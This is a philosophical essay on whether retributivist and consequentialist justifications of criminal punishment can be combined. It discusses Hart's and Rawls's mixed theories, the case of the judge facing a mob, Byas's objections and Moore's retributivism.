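# Whether Retributivism and Consequentialism Are Compatible as Theories of Criminal Punishment

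## What the two theories claim, and five ways they might be compatible

Retributivism and consequentialism are the two traditional answers to the question of what justifies a state in punishing criminals. Retributivists hold that offenders deserve punishment for what they did. Consequentialists justify punishment by the good it will bring about, usually less crime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* recounts the many criticisms each camp has made of the other. People outside philosophy seem less inclined to choose, and many think both that a murderer deserves prison and that prisons ought to make everyone else safer. Whether one person can consistently hold both beliefs depends on what each theory claims and on what "compatible" means, since philosophers have tried to combine the two in several quite different ways.

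### Punishment and why it needs a justification

Hoskins and Duff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), describe legal punishment as a burden that expresses condemnation, deliberately imposed on a supposed offender for a supposed crime by a body that claims the authority to impose it. By this definition, a tax is not punishment, because its purpose is not to burden people, and neither is a parking ticket that deters without expressing condemnation. The word "supposed" allows for mistakes. Duindam points out in *How can punishment be justified?* that if a government jails a man for robbery, it punishes him even if he is innocent, so long as it believes him guilty. If it secretly locks him up for knowing about an illegal government program, it does not punish him, even if he did commit a robbery, because it did not jail him for the robbery.

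Duindam also uses an example to show why punishment needs defending. Suppose a neighbour finds out about the robbery and, instead of calling the police, locks the robber in a basement. That would be plainly wrong, yet for the robber the basement may be little worse than prison. Since the state does to offenders something that would ordinarily be wrong, they are entitled to ask for its reasons. Punishment also burdens innocent people, such as prisoners' families and the taxpayers who fund the system.

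Abolitionists think that no justification of punishment succeeds. Showing that retributivism and consequentialism are compatible would not refute abolitionism, since two theories can be consistent with each other and both be false.

### Consequentialism and the gap in it

Consequentialism is the view that the right act, rule or institution is the one with the best outcome. It combines a rule for ranking or scoring outcomes by how good they are, which can be called a value function, with an instruction to bring about the best available outcome. No one can follow the instruction without a ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but he thinks it reasonable to call it consequentialist, because it makes the rightness of an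 act depend only on consequences.

Utilitarians rank outcomes only by well-being, added up across people. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the view its classic form, took well-being to consist in pleasure and the absence of pain. *The Utilitarian Theory of Punishment*, a selection from his 1789 book, makes pain and pleasure the standard of right and wrong. It follows that "all punishment in itself is evil", since it hurts, and that a state should punish only where doing so prevents something worse. His successors mostly expect punishment to do this by deterring people from crime, keeping dangerous people away from the public, or reforming offenders. They consider it justified only if its burdens are acceptable and no gentler method would work as well.

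Pettit, in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, dates consequentialism to the middle of the twentieth century and describes it as a generalization of utilitarianism. Sinnott-Armstrong breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. One claim is that rightness depends only on consequences, and another is that pleasure and pain are the only things that matter in the consequences. G. E. Moore kept the first and rejected the second, adding beauty and knowledge to the list of goods. Later consequentialists have added friendship, freedom, fairness and desert.

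Much of the debate about compatibility depends on this difference between the two theories. Other effects being equal, a utilitarian must prefer a world containing only a crime to a world containing the crime and its punishment, because the first contains less pain. Consequentialism itself does not require this preference, since a consequentialist can hold that the punishment improves the whole even though pain is bad taken alone, much as Moore thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

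If a consequentialist may count anything when ranking outcomes, then perhaps every plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, as some philosophers have argued, and calling retributivism compatible with it would mean very little. Others restrict the name to theories whose ranking is agent-neutral, that is, the same whoever is acting. On that narrower usage, compatibility is a more substantial claim, because some retributive aims may not be expressible in a ranking that everybody shares.

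### Retributivism, positive and negative

Desert is what a person merits because of something about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) divides a claim about desert into the person who deserves, the thing deserved and the ground for deserving it. In criminal punishment, the person is the offender and the ground is culpable wrongdoing. Someone who takes another person's computer, honestly and reasonably believing it to be his own, is not culpable. The thing deserved is more contested. Many writers say it is suffering, while others say it is a loss of liberty, a life that goes less well, a feeling of guilt, or the punishment itself. Most also require proportionality, meaning that the severity of the punishment must match the seriousness of the wrong.

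Positive retributivists hold that desert gives a reason, or even a duty, to punish the guilty even when punishment achieves nothing else. Gertrude Ezorsky devised a test for this view, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Punishment*. In her imagined world, punishing criminals deters nobody, reforms nobody, keeps nobody out of circulation and gives victims no satisfaction. A positive retributivist must say that there is still a reason to punish. Ezorsky thought this odd and offered it as an objection. Whether or not the objection succeeds, the case shows that positive retributivism and utilitarianism contradict each other, since a utilitarian sees such punishment only as added misery. A consequentialist, however, may count the deserved punishment itself as a gain, so the case does not show that positive retributivism contradicts consequentialism.

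Desert need not be an overwhelming reason to punish. Hoskins and Duff call it an "in-principle sufficient" reason, and allow that the expense and moral drawbacks of punishing count against even trying to punish everyone who is guilty. The 2020 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* reports that American states spent over $51 billion on corrections in 2015. Punishment also brings wrongful convictions, abuses of power and harm to prisoners' families. *Retributive Justice* calls it implausible that giving wrongdoers what they deserve could justify all this without a large benefit in crime prevention. If that is right, even a committed retributivist must appeal partly to consequences to justify having prisons.

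Negative retributivists make the smaller claim that desert only limits punishment. The state may never punish the innocent, and may never punish the guilty more than they deserve. The reason to punish anyone must be something else, normally crime prevention. This view seems easier to reconcile with consequentialism than the rest of retributivism, but it contains a puzzle. If five years is the most an offender deserves, then presumably he deserves five years, and saying that someone deserves something ordinarily means that there is a reason to give it to him. Negative retributivists deny that there is such a reason. They could drop desert and say instead that an offender forfeits some of his right not to be punished, but then it is less clear why the amount forfeited should match the seriousness of the crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that people in this position should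 call their view a form of consequentialism with limits, not retributivism.

Immanuel Kant, Bentham's classic opponent on punishment, held that a court may never punish a person "merely as a means" to some other good, and that it should refuse to spare a condemned man even if he volunteers for dangerous medical experiments. But in the passage that Duindam reprints, Kant does allow people to consider what good a punishment could do, though only after a court has found the offender punishable.

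### The claim about value and the claim about duty

Positive retributivists often make two claims without distinguishing them. One is a claim about value, that deserved punishment is intrinsically good, meaning good apart from its effects. The other is a claim about duty, that someone, usually the state, ought to impose it.

Neither claim follows from the other. David Dolinko imagined a father who leaves nearly everything to a worthless son and very little to a loving one. The loving son deserves at least half, and it might well be better if he had it, but nobody may take the money from his brother and give it to him. In the same way, it could be good that an offender suffers and still be wrong for anyone to make him suffer. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* similarly concedes that if we stipulate a retributivist meaning for "justice", a punishment can be just in that sense and still be morally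 wrong.

One can also accept a duty to punish without accepting that a wrongdoer's suffering is good. Leora Dahan Katz argues that someone who stands in the right relation to a wrongdoer and carries on as before acquiesces in the wrong, which is itself a lesser wrong. That person therefore has a reason to respond, sometimes by punishing. This argument doesn't depend on suffering being good. Michael Moore, the best-known living defender of retributivism, asserts both the duty and the value of suffering, and his readers disagree about whether he bases the first on the second.

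Berman (2011), in *Two Kinds of Retributivism*, objects to the usual division of theories into retributivist and consequentialist, because many recognizably retributivist theories have a consequentialist structure. On these theories, which he calls "consequentialist retributivism", the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself and the state has some reason to bring it about. This view fully includes the retributivist claim about value, but the claim about duty, that wrongdoers must be punished, is harder to include. A judge who thinks she has a duty to punish the offender in front of her does not obviously mean that she should do whatever produces the most deserved punishment overall.

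### What balancing the scales might mean

Retributivists often say that punishment balances the scales. This image appears in Kant, who wanted the needle on the scale of justice to lean no further to one side than to the other. The image can stand for at least three different ideas.

Retribution can mean paying back, a sense carried by the word's Latin root. The anthropologist Didier Fassin connects this sense with the compensation that one tribe paid another to keep the peace. Compensation gives the injured side something, but it is harder to see how an offender pays anyone by being imprisoned. Some retributivists answer that a crime creates a moral debt to the victim in addition to the material one, so a thief who returns the money still owes something. They then have to explain what is still owed and how punishment provides it. The old rule of an eye for an eye specifies payment in kind.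 It sounds severe now, but its original purpose was to stop people from taking more than they had lost.

Another idea is that punishment restores a fair distribution of burdens. Herbert Morris argued in 1968 that everyone benefits from living under law, which requires each person to exercise self-restraint. Offenders keep the benefit without exercising the restraint, and punishment removes this unfair advantage. The account explains why punishing is the state's business, but it is less good at explaining how much to punish. A successful fraud may give the offender a much larger advantage than a killing in a moment of rage, since most people have no wish to kill and give up little by refraining, yet the killing is the worse crime. Free riding also seems a strange description of what is wrong with murder.

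The scales can also stand for a fit between what people get and what they deserve. On this view, things are out of balance because a person who did something terrible is living well, not because anyone has a debt to repay. The fit could be between a particular crime and its punishment, or between a person's conduct over a whole life and their happiness. On the whole-life version, however, a person might do enough good deeds to commit a crime later without deserving punishment, which most retributivists would find intolerable.

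Which combinations look possible depends on whether one thinks of retributive justice as a fit between treatment and desert or as the settling of a debt. A consequentialist can rank outcomes by how well treatment fits desert, because that fit is a feature of outcomes. The idea of a debt doesn't specify what would settle it, and one possibility is work or hardship that protects other people from crime.

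### Five senses of "compatible"

No ingenuity will reconcile utilitarianism with positive retributivism if both are to be complete accounts of what justifies punishment. Each of the ways of combining the theories changes something: the list of goods, the scope of one theory, the meaning of desert, or the level at which the two have to agree. Some produce what philosophers call a mixed theory, which gives retributive and consequentialist considerations separate jobs. Berman (2008), in *Punishment and Justification*, suggested that such a theory becomes easier to understand once we are clear about what someone is asking for when they demand a justification. The five senses are these:

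1. The theories answer different questions, so that preventing crime explains why there should be a system of punishment at all while desert settles who may undergo it, as in the division that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous.
2. Desert is one of the goods to be promoted, alongside safety and happiness, which is Berman's consequentialist retributivism.
3. Desert limits the pursuit of other goods, so that the state punishes in order to prevent crime but never punishes the innocent and never exceeds what the guilty deserve. (Hart's theory contains a limit of this kind too, but one can accept the limit without dividing up the questions as he did.)
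4. The theories recommend the same punishments in practice for different reasons, as when a utilitarian punishes a graver crime more heavily because there is more harm to prevent and a retributivist does so because the offender deserves more.
5. Preventing crime is part of what offenders deserve, as on Alec Walen's view that a criminal owes the public a debt and can pay some of it by enduring hardship that deters others.

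## The innocent man and the mob: separate rules for legislators and judges

The most familiar objection to consequentialist theories of punishment is a story about a riot. In Philippa Foot's 1967 version, rioters demand that a judge find the culprit for a crime, and threaten to take revenge on one section of the community if he fails. Nobody knows who the culprit is, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. H. J. McCloskey had published a similar story ten years earlier, about a sheriff who can head off race riots by framing a black man for a rape. These stories work only if there is no easier way to prevent the violence, so Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, adds that nobody can placate or overpower the mob and that the real culprit will not turn up soon.

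If punishment is right whenever it has better consequences than the alternatives, and hanging one innocent man has better consequences than a massacre, then the judge ought to hang him. Most people think he ought not to. A consequentialist can reply that the hanging would not have better consequences, that the judge should go ahead, or that the theory should guide only the people who design a system of punishment and not the judge who works in it. Philosophers have put most of their effort into this last reply, which is also a way to make consequentialism compatible with retributivism, since it leaves judges free to convict only the guilty.

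Any proposed solution has to deal with what is wrong with hanging the innocent man. Byas mentions that the hanging uses one person as a mere means to the safety of others. It also lets the rioters' bloodlust determine what the judge ought to do, since without their threat there would be no reason to kill the man. And the judge uses the criminal law, which exists to respond to wrongs such as murder, to commit such a wrong.

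In the unpublished paper *Punishment* (2002), Jonathan Bennett objects to utilitarian reasoning even when it reaches the right verdict. Most of us think that whether a defendant is guilty matters directly when we decide what to do with him. A utilitarian can consider an innocent defendant's innocence only through its effects, such as his bitterness at unjust treatment or the risk that someone will discover the truth. So a utilitarian who acquits him seems to do so for the wrong reason.

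Positive and negative retributivists both have to refuse to frame the man. Retributivism and utilitarianism therefore recommend the same punishments only where the facts happen to cooperate. (A consequentialist who counts undeserved suffering as an extra evil would do the sum differently, which is the idea behind Feldman's formula, discussed below.)

### Nielsen's two replies

According to Byas's summary, Kai Nielsen defended consequentialism against the story in 1972 by arguing that word of the fraud would eventually get out. People would then stop trusting verdicts, mobs would learn that threats work, and less scrupulous judges would feel freer to convict innocent people in other cases. Given these effects, the judge would do more harm by giving in than by facing the riot.

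This is plausible as a claim about real judges, because framing someone usually takes false evidence and other people's help, and such secrets are hard to keep. But a critic can change the story so that only the judge knows and he dies without telling anyone. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, thought that examples this fanciful lose much of their force. That seems partly right. When we react with horror to a judge who is certain that nobody will ever find out, we may be thinking of all the judges who would be certain and mistaken. Still, this does not answer the critic's main point that the innocent man's safety should not depend on how likely the secret is to leak.

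Nielsen also replied that the hanging might sometimes be right. If the alternative were the destruction of the universe, sparing one innocent person would be hard to defend. The Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart took a similar line, less comfortably, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). Smart admitted that anyone with a normal upbringing would find it acutely unsatisfactory that injustice could be right. But he thought the rival view also had an unsatisfactory implication, that people should sometimes leave great and avoidable misery alone, and he doubted that anyone could weigh a serious injustice against hundreds of painful deaths.

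Examples in which the whole universe is at stake refute only an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. A retributivist can give up the absolute ban and still hold that a judge may not frame someone to stop a riot. This position conflicts with utilitarianism, which requires hanging one innocent person to save two if the hanging has no other effects.

### Making guilt part of the meaning of punishment

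Anthony Quinton argued in 1954 that punishing the innocent is logically impossible because punishment is, by definition, a response to lawbreaking. On this view, retributivists are right about what "punishment" means, utilitarians are right about what makes the practice worth having, and their theories do not conflict.

H. L. A. Hart called this move the "definitional stop" and rejected it. As Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, the definition doesn't even match how we use the word. Courts punish people they mistakenly believe did something wrong, and rulers have often punished whole groups for what one member did. Hart's more important objection was that the definition avoids the question. Even if punishment did by definition exclude the innocent, we would still want to know why we should have punishment rather than some other practice. Barbara Wootton,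 a British social scientist, regarded the concern with guilt as irrational, and a society that agreed with her could detain and treat dangerous people whether or not they had committed crimes. A definition gives us no reason to prefer punishment to that. It also doesn't help the man facing the mob, since the judge can concede that hanging him would not be punishment and hang him anyway.

Flew (1954), in *The Justification of Punishment*, made a more careful claim about the word "punishment". He allowed that we can speak of punishing an innocent person in a single case, but thought that a system of scapegoating could hardly be called a system of punishment. This distinction between a single act and a system became the basis of a much better argument than Quinton's.

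### Rawls and the practice of telishment

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) imagines a boy asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and that a court tried him and found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father will say something about protecting good people from bad ones. His answer about J is retributive and his answer about jails is utilitarian, but they don't contradict each other. Rawls proposes that judges should justify their decisions retributively, by reference to a past offence, and that legislators should justify the system by its future benefits. He grants that this makes the utilitarian view more fundamental, since legislators decide whether to have criminal law at all, and if they do, they have chosen a system that works retributively in particular cases.

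Rawls was responding to an earlier example similar to the riot story. In 1947, E. F. Carritt objected that if a very cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, utilitarians would have to say that "we" are justified in hanging an innocent man as an example, so long as everyone thought him guilty. Rawls asked who "we" are. Somebody must have the authority to choose the victim, and the institution's rules must specify who, so the utilitarian has to judge the whole institution, not just one useful hanging.

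Rawls described an institution he called "telishment", whose officials may arrange a trial to condemn an innocent man whenever they think this would be best for society, provided there is a wave of similar crimes at the time. He imagined the officials as senior judges who would consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature. It is hard to see who could check these people, or how anyone could tell an authorized deception from an unauthorized one. Everybody else would wonder whether the state had punished or telished each convict, whether to feel sorry for him, and whether they might be next. Rawls compared ordinary punishment to a price system, since people know the penalty for a crime in advance. Telishment is more like a shop where prices change at random and customers learn them only after agreeing to buy. He concluded that a utilitarian justification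 for telishment is "most unlikely".

That conclusion is a forecast, and Rawls offers no evidence for it beyond asking us to picture how the institution would work. The forecast is still convincing, largely because he insists that the powers of officials must be public. Framing people deters others only if those others believe the victims are guilty, and a society that openly gives its officials the power to frame people makes every conviction doubtful. But the judge facing the mob wants to commit a single fraud, not set up an institution, and Rawls needs a further argument to show that he may not.

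### Whether the judge has a reason to follow the rule

Rawls also distinguished two views of rules. On the summary view, rules record what has usually turned out best, and a person may set them aside in unusual cases. On the practice view, rules define an activity, and some acts do not exist without them. Anyone can swing a piece of wood, but a batter can strike out only in a game of baseball. If he asked for a fourth strike on the ground that it would be best on the whole, people would take it as a joke. Similarly, someone whose only excuse for breaking a promise is that it was best on the whole has misunderstood promising, because the point of a promise is to give up that excuse. Rawls thought that punishment is also a practice, so a judge has only the discretion the rules give him, not a general licence to do good. If he wants to question the rules, he must do so as a reformer.

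The baseball analogy shows less than Rawls needs. Suppose a gunman will shoot a spectator unless the umpire calls a runner safe who was plainly out. An umpire who makes the false call may understand baseball perfectly, and hardly anyone would blame him, but he can't defend the call as good umpiring. Likewise, the judge can't defend the hanging as good judging, and he may not want to. If consequences settle what a person ought to do, the fact that framing someone is not a judicial act doesn't show that the judge ought not to do it.

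Rawls also conceded that utilitarians would want every practice to allow exceptions when following its rules would have extremely severe consequences, and a massacre presumably qualifies. But a public rule that let judges frame people in such emergencies would be telishment with a higher threshold, and his objections to telishment would apply to it.

Some consequentialists rely instead on the fallibility of judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their argument that officials cannot reliably identify the rare cases in which punishing an innocent person would be best, so they should think and act as if it were always wrong. This is a good reason to train judges not to look for exceptions and for a judge to distrust his own certainty, but it gives a judge who has correctly identified an exception no reason to refrain from punishing. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian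 approach to punishment*, held that judging rules by their utility is no more satisfactory here than judging acts that way. Bernard Williams, in his critique of utilitarianism in the book he wrote with Smart, also thought that utilitarians who rely too heavily on such indirect devices lose the point of being utilitarians.

Gardner is more sympathetic to Rawls. On Gardner's reading, a rule of a practice is itself a reason to act, sometimes against the balance of underlying reasons. A judge who breaks the rule has failed to act on a real reason and can sensibly regret it, even if the rule and the exception both serve the single value of avoiding suffering. So a judge who sees that the hanging would do more good still has some reason to refuse. But if all the force of that reason comes from the suffering the rule usually prevents, it is hard to see why it should win in a case where following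 the rule would cause suffering.

### Hart's separate questions

Hart also thought that philosophers had been giving one answer to several questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these as why we should have a system of punishment at all, who may properly be punished, and how much they should be punished. *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, an article in *Philosophy*, divides the subject a little differently, into the institution, any particular operation of it, the penalties for whole classes of offence, and the penalty for one offender.

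Hart's answer to the question about the system was thoroughly consequentialist. Gardner reports that he counted the suffering of the guilty as a cost of punishment and never as a benefit. A society could intelligibly make that suffering the aim of its criminal justice system, Hart thought, but it would be immoral to do so. His answer to the question of whom to punish was that the state should punish only offenders, for their offences. (On the question of how much, desert can serve as an upper limit, which is how some sentencing codes discussed later use it.)

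Bentham hoped to derive the protection of the innocent from the aim of deterrence. He reasoned that threats cannot deter people who have committed no offence, so punishing them is useless. Hart called this a "spectacular non sequitur", since hanging an innocent man may deter everyone else. He was kinder to Rawls but rejected his solution too. Most critics complain that a utilitarian rule against punishing the innocent would give way in extreme cases. Hart agreed that it sometimes should, but objected that, on a utilitarian account, nothing of a different kind is lost when it does. Gardner compares the exchange to giving up some yoghurt for a larger amount of the same yoghurt, but he thinks Hart missed Rawls's point about rules, because a person can regret failing to act on a reason even when only one value is at stake. Still, Hart was surely right that many of us would regard the hanging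 as a sacrifice of something other than happiness.

Hart appealed to fairness. According to Pomona College's *Hart's combined theory*, people should have a chance to avoid punishment by obeying the law. The framed man had no such chance. Hart's judge therefore has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the rule's benefits, so it remains even when breaking the rule would do more good. Enough deaths might outweigh that reason, but it would still count against punishing him, which Rawls can't easily claim.

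Hart's theory is consistent, but it gives neither side everything it wanted. Consequences no longer justify everything about punishment, and little retributivism remains, since Hart denied that the suffering of the guilty is good and protected the innocent by appeal to fairness. A positive retributivist who accepted his terms would have to give up her view's distinctive claim. Berman makes roughly this point when he says that many people find the best-known mixed theories unsatisfactory because they leave retributivist arguments too marginal a place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could also reverse the arrangement, making desert the reason for having the system and forbidding punishments that increase crime.

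### Prevention as the goal, desert as the permission

David Dolinko gave the name "modest retributivism" to a view in which desert has a larger role. On this view, our goal in punishing may well be to deter crime or protect the public, but a person's desert is what makes it morally permissible to punish him. The framed man deserves no punishment, so the judge may not hang him, however many lives that would save.

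Dolinko didn't believe that desert can supply this permission, because we do not generally think that we may violate people's rights whenever they deserve the result. He used the example of the worthless son who keeps the inheritance to make this point. He also described a callous rich man who blames the poor for their poverty. The man may deserve to lose his money and learn what poverty is like, but nobody may rob him to teach him this. Similarly, a woman who knowingly makes excuses for a brutal regime may deserve to feel what its victims feel, but it would still be wrong to torture her.

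Fischer (2006), in *Punishment and Desert*, replies that these examples concern the wrong kind of desert. Like Hart, Fischer separates the question of when the state may punish from the question of why it may punish in those circumstances. He answers the first, for the sake of argument, with John Stuart Mill's principle that the state has a reason to prohibit conduct likely to harm others, together with a similar principle about serious offence and a weighing of the interests on each side. The retributivist answers the second by saying that a person who violates others' rights in these ways deserves punishment for it. The worthless son and the callous rich man have not violated anyone's rights in the relevant way. A retributivist of Fischer's kind never claimed that the state may give people whatever they deserve, so she has no reason to say that it may take their money.

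Dolinko put the obvious objection to Fischer in a letter. If deserving a certain treatment doesn't in general make it permissible, then the fact that a criminal deserves punishment doesn't by itself explain why we may punish him. Fischer admits the gap and says he has no argument to close it. He says that a retributivist may reasonably treat it as a considered judgment that violating someone's rights justifies punishment, and that philosophers cannot prove every step.

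Dolinko and Fischer both seem to be right. None of the people in Dolinko's examples has committed the sort of wrong that modest retributivists have in mind, so the examples don't refute the view. But Fischer offers nothing to persuade someone who doubts that desert creates a permission to punish. Modest retributivism can take prevention as its goal without contradiction, but it doesn't explain why desert makes punishment permissible, which is the only role it gives desert.

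### What legislatures and courts can know

The philosopher Matthew Altman has given the fullest recent defense of the division between legislators and judges, in *A Theory of Legal Punishment* (2021) and a later handbook chapter. He thinks neither theory is enough alone, because consequentialism ignores how the law expresses a community's resentment at wrongdoing, and any plausible legal system must care about some things besides retribution. He therefore justifies the institution of punishment by its consequences, and the choice of whom to punish and how much by what offenders deserve. He thinks the opposite arrangement, with retributivist legislators, makes less sense.

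Part of his case, as Byas explains, rests on what different officials can find out. The state has two obligations, to preserve public order and to express rightful resentment. Legislatures are better placed to study the wide effects of a policy, and courts to establish what one defendant did. Since nobody can be obligated to do what they cannot do, the first obligation falls mainly on legislatures and the second mainly on courts.

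This account is sensible for ordinary cases, since a judge sentencing a burglar has little idea how another six months will affect the burglary rate. It helps less with the mob, because in that story the judge knows exactly what will happen if he refuses to punish the innocent man, and an argument based on judges' ignorance gives him no reason to disregard what he knows. Altman has other arguments for keeping consequentialism out of the courts, but one of them is that it would lead judges to punish the innocent, which is the objection that separate rules for legislators and judges were supposed to answer.

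Whitley Kaufman charges that mixed theories are hopelessly ad hoc, meaning that their defenders add the retributive part simply to escape the objection. How fair this is depends on the theory. The charge seems fair against Quinton, whose definition only rules out the embarrassing case. Altman's point about what courts can know has a basis of its own, even if it does not cover the case of the judge and the mob. Hart has a better answer, because the idea that people should have a chance to avoid punishment also helps explain why the law excuses someone who could not have acted otherwise. Richard Lippke raises a different worry, that the two theories rely on incompatible views of offenders and their responsibility.

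### The mob goes to the legislature

In his paper for the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Byas sets these criticisms aside. He argues that even if the division between legislators and judges is principled and coherent, it does not escape the problem, because a mob can threaten a legislature as easily as a judge. He offers two cases.

In Political Necessity, the party in power has what you consider a perfect penal policy. The opposition wants to criminalize harmless conduct and introduce punishments, such as public torture, that are so brutal they do more harm than good. Reliable polls show that the opposition will win by a landslide unless the governing party introduces some of these punishments itself. In Safer Sacrifice, a country has no law against blasphemy, and such a law would be unjust. But vigilantes are about to enforce their own ban with great violence, and the police and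 army are too weak, and in part too sympathetic, to stop them. If the legislature passes a blasphemy law and enforces it mostly with fines, this will satisfy enough vigilantes to end the threat.

Legislators who care only about consequences must pass the brutal punishments in the first country and the blasphemy law in the second. They then sacrifice some people to protect others and let an unreasonable crowd dictate what they do. They also use the criminal law, which they established to protect the public, to harm people when the only benefit is that others will stop threatening worse. These were the same reasons for thinking that the judge should not hang the innocent man.

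Safer Sacrifice also challenges Rawls's reassurance to retributivists, who might wonder whether people who break a utilitarian's laws really deserve punishment. Rawls answered that such laws prohibit only acts that would spread terror and alarm if the state tolerated them, and that retributivists will hardly deny that those acts are wrong. In Byas's country, tolerating blasphemy would spread terror, but only because of the vigilantes. A court that scrupulously convicted only people who had broken the blasphemy law could still punish people who had done nothing to deserve it.

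Defenders of the division can reply that there may be some other way to win the election or control the vigilantes. They can also say that a party that adopts cruel punishments will corrupt itself and drive away its best supporters, or that a fine for blasphemy is not so terrible when the alternative is murder. Byas grants that these replies have some force, but he argues that Nielsen could say the same about the judge. If it is evasive for a consequentialist to cite long-run effects to explain why the judge shouldn't hang the man, it is evasive here too. Byas concludes that the objection about punishing the innocent gives no reason to prefer the divided theory to plain consequentialism.

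One important difference seems to be that a citizen can avoid the fine by keeping quiet about religion, while the framed man could have done nothing to save himself. The hanging is therefore worse by Hart's standard of fairness. Byas answers that a legislature guided only by consequences might rush a law through and enforce it at once, or apply it to acts committed before it passed. Rawls would deny that retroactive penalties count as punishment, because his definition requires the law to exist before the offence, and he could repeat his objections to unpredictable prices. Those objections are good ones against a standing practice of retroactive laws, but they are weaker against a single such law in an emergency, just as they were against a single hanging.

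The hardest case for the divided theory may be one that Byas takes from Saul Smilansky, because it involves no mob. Somebody must set the standard of proof for criminal trials, and any standard lets some guilty people go and convicts some innocent ones. Smilansky argued in 1990 that utilitarians might have to lower the standard a great deal. If more convictions deterred or locked up enough criminals, an innocent person might gain more safety from crime than he lost through the added risk of a wrongful conviction. A legislature that lowered the standard for this reason would knowingly cause many more innocent people to be punished, without interfering in any trial. Altman has replied that this does not trouble a consequentialist who aims to protect rights. Byas doubts it, because crime violates rights too, and someone who wanted to minimize violations of rights would accept the smaller risk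 to avoid the greater.

The natural remedy is to restrain legislators as well as judges, allowing them to pursue prevention only through deserved punishments. Byas agrees that this would greatly reduce the problem and might resolve it. Altman has called himself a negative retributivist, though he says little about what this would forbid a legislature to do. Hart seems to be in a stronger position. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, his principles against punishing the innocent and against excessive harshness limit the pursuit of prevention in general, so Byas's cases count more heavily against theories that let legislators decide by consequences alone.

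One of Byas's two doubts about the remedy is that the resulting theory may just be retributivism, because retributivists such as Michael Moore already accept that consequences matter in designing the criminal law. This is a problem for anyone who wants to defend a distinct third theory, but much less so for someone asking whether desert and prevention are compatible, since a theory that pursues prevention within the limits of desert is consistent whatever we call it.

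His other doubt is more serious. Desert can restrain legislators only if people deserve particular punishments before there is any law, and legislators can tell at least roughly what those punishments are. Yet people often want consequentialist legislators because they believe nobody can measure desert in this way. A legislature setting the maximum sentence for vandalism would need to know how much a vandal deserves. If it can find out, retributivists can use the same kind of knowledge to write the whole criminal code. If it can't, it can't tell when a sentence that prevents vandalism is too harsh.

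## The comfortable prisoner: whether deserved punishment is good in itself

In the story of the mob, desert protects an innocent man. Positive retributivists think desert is also a reason to punish people who have done something terrible, even when punishing them would help nobody. Testing that claim requires a guilty offender whom there is no other reason to punish. Michael Moore devised several such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a detailed example based on them.

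### The rapist and the last murderer

You are a judge sentencing a convicted rapist. Since the crime, an illness has left him too weak to attack anyone again, and he has enough money that he will never need to steal, so prison would protect nobody from him. Letting him go might embolden other people, but you can prevent that by sending him to a tropical island of his choice. He may enjoy himself there as long as he regularly reports to a prison, puts on a uniform and lets someone film him. The public will see the footage and believe that he is suffering, and nobody will ever discover the truth.

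Many people think that sentencing the man to the island would be unjust. If they are right, something other than prevention matters, since the island prevents as much crime as a cell would. A utilitarian has to prefer the island, because it deters the same people and spares the man years of misery.

The case is flawed because the judge deceives everybody, including the victim, so someone might object to the lie and not to the rapist's comfort. Kant's most famous example contains no deception. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he imagined a people living on an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world while a condemned murderer is still in their prison. Soon there will be no society for his execution to protect, but Kant held that they must execute him before they leave. He gave two reasons: the murderer should get what his deeds deserve, and the islanders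 would otherwise share in the guilt of his crime. The first is about what happens to the murderer and the second is about what the islanders do, and philosophers have since developed them into quite different theories.

Kant's example has its own distractions. The murderer might kill again wherever he settles, so we have to add that he is harmless. And many people would want the islanders neither to free him nor to kill him.

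Neither case shows how much desert matters. In *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, Brian Rosebury considers how much weight justice could have against happiness and suffering. It might outweigh any amount of happiness, which he takes to be Kant's reason for executing murderers whatever the consequences. It might only break ties, in which case retributivists would concede nearly everything to utilitarians. Or it might be worth some suffering but not an unlimited amount, as almost all retributivists now believe. Anyone who rejects the island sentence must think that desert does more than break ties, because the island contains more happiness than the prison. But the case shows only that desert can outweigh one rapist's comfort, not that it could outweigh the cost of a prison system.

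### Moore's argument from guilt

Moore developed his theory most fully in *Placing Blame* (1997), which Husak, in *Retribution in Criminal Theory*, thought was perhaps the most comprehensive study of the foundations of criminal law since Bentham. Moore holds both that deserved punishment is intrinsically good and that the state has a duty to impose it, though he accepts that desert has to be weighed against the drawbacks of punishing. Preventing crime can help to offset those drawbacks, but in Moore's view only desert justifies punishing anyone.

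Moore argues for this view on the grounds that retributivism best explains particular judgments we already believe to be true, such as the judgment about the rapist. He does not derive it from a deeper principle. For his argument to work, he must show that most people make these judgments and that there is no good reason to distrust them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the first step as clearly correct. Hanna (2019), in *Hitting Retributivism Where It Hurts*, is less sure, and presents evidence that many people have intuitions inconsistent with a principle retributivists usually assume. The principle is that when someone deserves something, it is intrinsically good that she get it or there is some non-instrumental reason to give it to her. People could have such intuitions and still reject the island sentence. But Moore's method requires a theory that fits our judgments as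 a whole, so he can't rely only on the convenient ones.

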